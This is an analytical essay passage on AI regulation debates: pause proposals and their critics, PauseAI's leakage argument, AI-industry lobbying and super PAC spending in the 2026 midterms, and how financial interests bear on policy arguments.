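It is contradictory to claim that a rule on one use of AI will leave other uses alone, and then to oppose that rule because it will slow them. a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (January 2026) comes close to this. According to a summary, the speakers want rules on uses for now, but say that uncertainty about regulation is already discouraging American companies from releasing open models. Proposals to regulate uses also create uncertainty, so a16z would need to explain why they discourage companies less.

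Uncertainty can have this effect, as it seems to have had on American stem-cell research in 2001. But AI companies also have a commercial reason to keep their models closed, because they can charge for access. The podcast's claim needs evidence that separates the two motives, such as a company changing its plans after a particular bill appeared.

### Whether a pause would delay cures

In August 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for a pause on AI development, a month before introducing the bill to ban superintelligence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied with *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), which argues that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs, a surge in new businesses founded by young people, and improvements in farming and public services.

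These examples are stronger arguments against a ban on using AI than against a pause on developing it. During a pause, farmers and young entrepreneurs could keep using the models that already benefit them. They would lose only the improvements that better models would have brought.

The medical example is stronger, because researchers may need better models to make new discoveries. A Stanford team used AI to help create viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria. Sanders cited this work as a danger, and Londoño cites it as a benefit. Both could be right, since the ability to design viruses can be used to cause harm or to treat disease. Whether a pause would have prevented the discovery depends on whether it covered specialised biology models or only large general ones.

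Londoño also argues that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. This argument relies on leakage to developers or countries that don't pause, so it applies to a pause by American companies alone but is weaker against an international pause that governments could enforce.

R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* made a similar case in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its three authors, from different think tanks, had served together on an AI commission set up by the US Chamber of Commerce. They had heard at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that detects strokes and cancers early, and they warned that a pause "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances".

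They described the letter as a call to freeze research and deployment, but it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. A hospital could have kept developing a program to detect strokes in brain scans. Even if the pause had stopped all improvement in general models for six months, other uses would have lost less than four months of progress, given the dependence of 0.6 assumed earlier.

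A delay of that length can still matter a great deal. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a 3.6-month delay would mean about 3,000 more deaths. Supporters of a pause should have to explain why its benefits justify such a loss. But to establish the loss, opponents would need to identify which treatments depend on the paused models and how long the pause would delay them, not just list promising uses of AI.

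### The argument that narrow rules leak

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an indefinite international pause on the largest general models. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that a rule against general models might fail because a powerful narrow model could develop dangerous abilities too. For example, an image generator might learn to produce pictures of working program code.

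This argument depends on transfer within a model, but PauseAI neither estimates the size of that transfer nor cites an experiment. Transfer is often weak between tasks that have little in common, so the image generator is an unconvincing example. Moonshot's limited success in reducing hacking ability is much better evidence of leakage, but filtering out medical facts worked well in small models. "Narrow rules leak" is therefore a good argument against only some narrow rules.

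Large spillovers alone don't settle whether a narrow rule or a broad pause is better. A narrow rule that prevents a fifth of the progress in hacking while barely slowing medicine may be better than a broad pause that prevents most of that progress but also holds back medicine. Supporters of the broad pause need to compare the side effects of both policies, as well as how much progress in hacking each would prevent.

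Advances outside the scope of a broad pause can undermine it too, as PauseAI acknowledges. Its proposal covers any model with more than a trillion parameters, any that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and any that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. But better methods can make smaller models dangerous, so PauseAI also supports pausing relevant research on methods. Chips would also keep improving during a pause. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who calculates that if the performance available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, chips will be 16 times as good after a ten-year pause. Developers could make very rapid progress once the pause ended, so PauseAI also supports pausing relevant chip improvements.

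Each of these extensions closes a gap in the restrictions but has more side effects, because scientists and hospitals also benefit from better chips and methods. PauseAI answers worries about lost benefits by noting that almost all narrow models, such as those for medical diagnosis, are small enough to fall outside its proposed limits.

PauseAI thus treats AI uses as linked when it argues against narrow rules and as separable when it defends its own proposal. As with a16z, the two claims can be consistent, in this case if the danger comes mainly from large general models and medicine mainly needs small ones. A program that reads X-rays may need only a small model, but a hospital assistant built on a leading general model now relies on one far more capable than GPT-4.

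### Lobbying and campaign spending

AI companies have rapidly increased their lobbying spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Older companies still spent more. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million over the same months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These companies also lobby on subjects other than AI.

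Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, their leaders, and their investors gave before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to groups that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks of super PACs spent on opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the founders of a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic stipulated that its donations to a nonprofit associated with Public First could not pay for election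 campaigns (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

The networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat Bores but did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

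The money had little visible effect in November. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

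Election results don't measure all the influence that money buys. White points out that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from politicians' fear of its spending, which can change how they vote on bills without changing who holds a seat. When the industry loses expensive races, that fear should decrease. To measure the effect on legislation, researchers would have to compare how similar politicians treated the same bill with and without the threat of spending against them.

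### Interested arguments and false ones

A financial interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. OpenAI had an obvious interest in changing the EU's "sufficient reasons" clause, but it was right that the clause rewarded developers for ignoring misuse. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, argued that SB 1047 would harm American innovation, and Fortune (2024) reports that her startup had raised $230 million. She might have gained from the veto, but that has no bearing on whether the bill would have harmed innovation.

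People's interests help predict what they leave out. A company that opposes a rule has a strong incentive to describe its side effects and little incentive to estimate the harm it would prevent. A group that wants a pause has the opposite incentives. The Chamber of Commerce could therefore mislead Newsom without writing anything false, by giving the value of all generative AI when he needed the cost of one bill.

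An argument that goes against the speaker's interest usually deserves more trust, provided the speaker gives something up by making it. In its white paper, OpenAI agreed that systems that make hiring decisions should count as high-risk. But its policies already ruled out most of the uses on the EU's high-risk list, so it gave up very little business by agreeing.

Support for regulation can be self-interested too. If Perault is right that complicated rules favour companies with more lawyers, the safeguards Anthropic supports could give it an advantage over smaller competitors, though it may also sincerely believe they are necessary. Legislators don't have to work out which motive is stronger, because the safeguards would prevent the same amount of harm either way.
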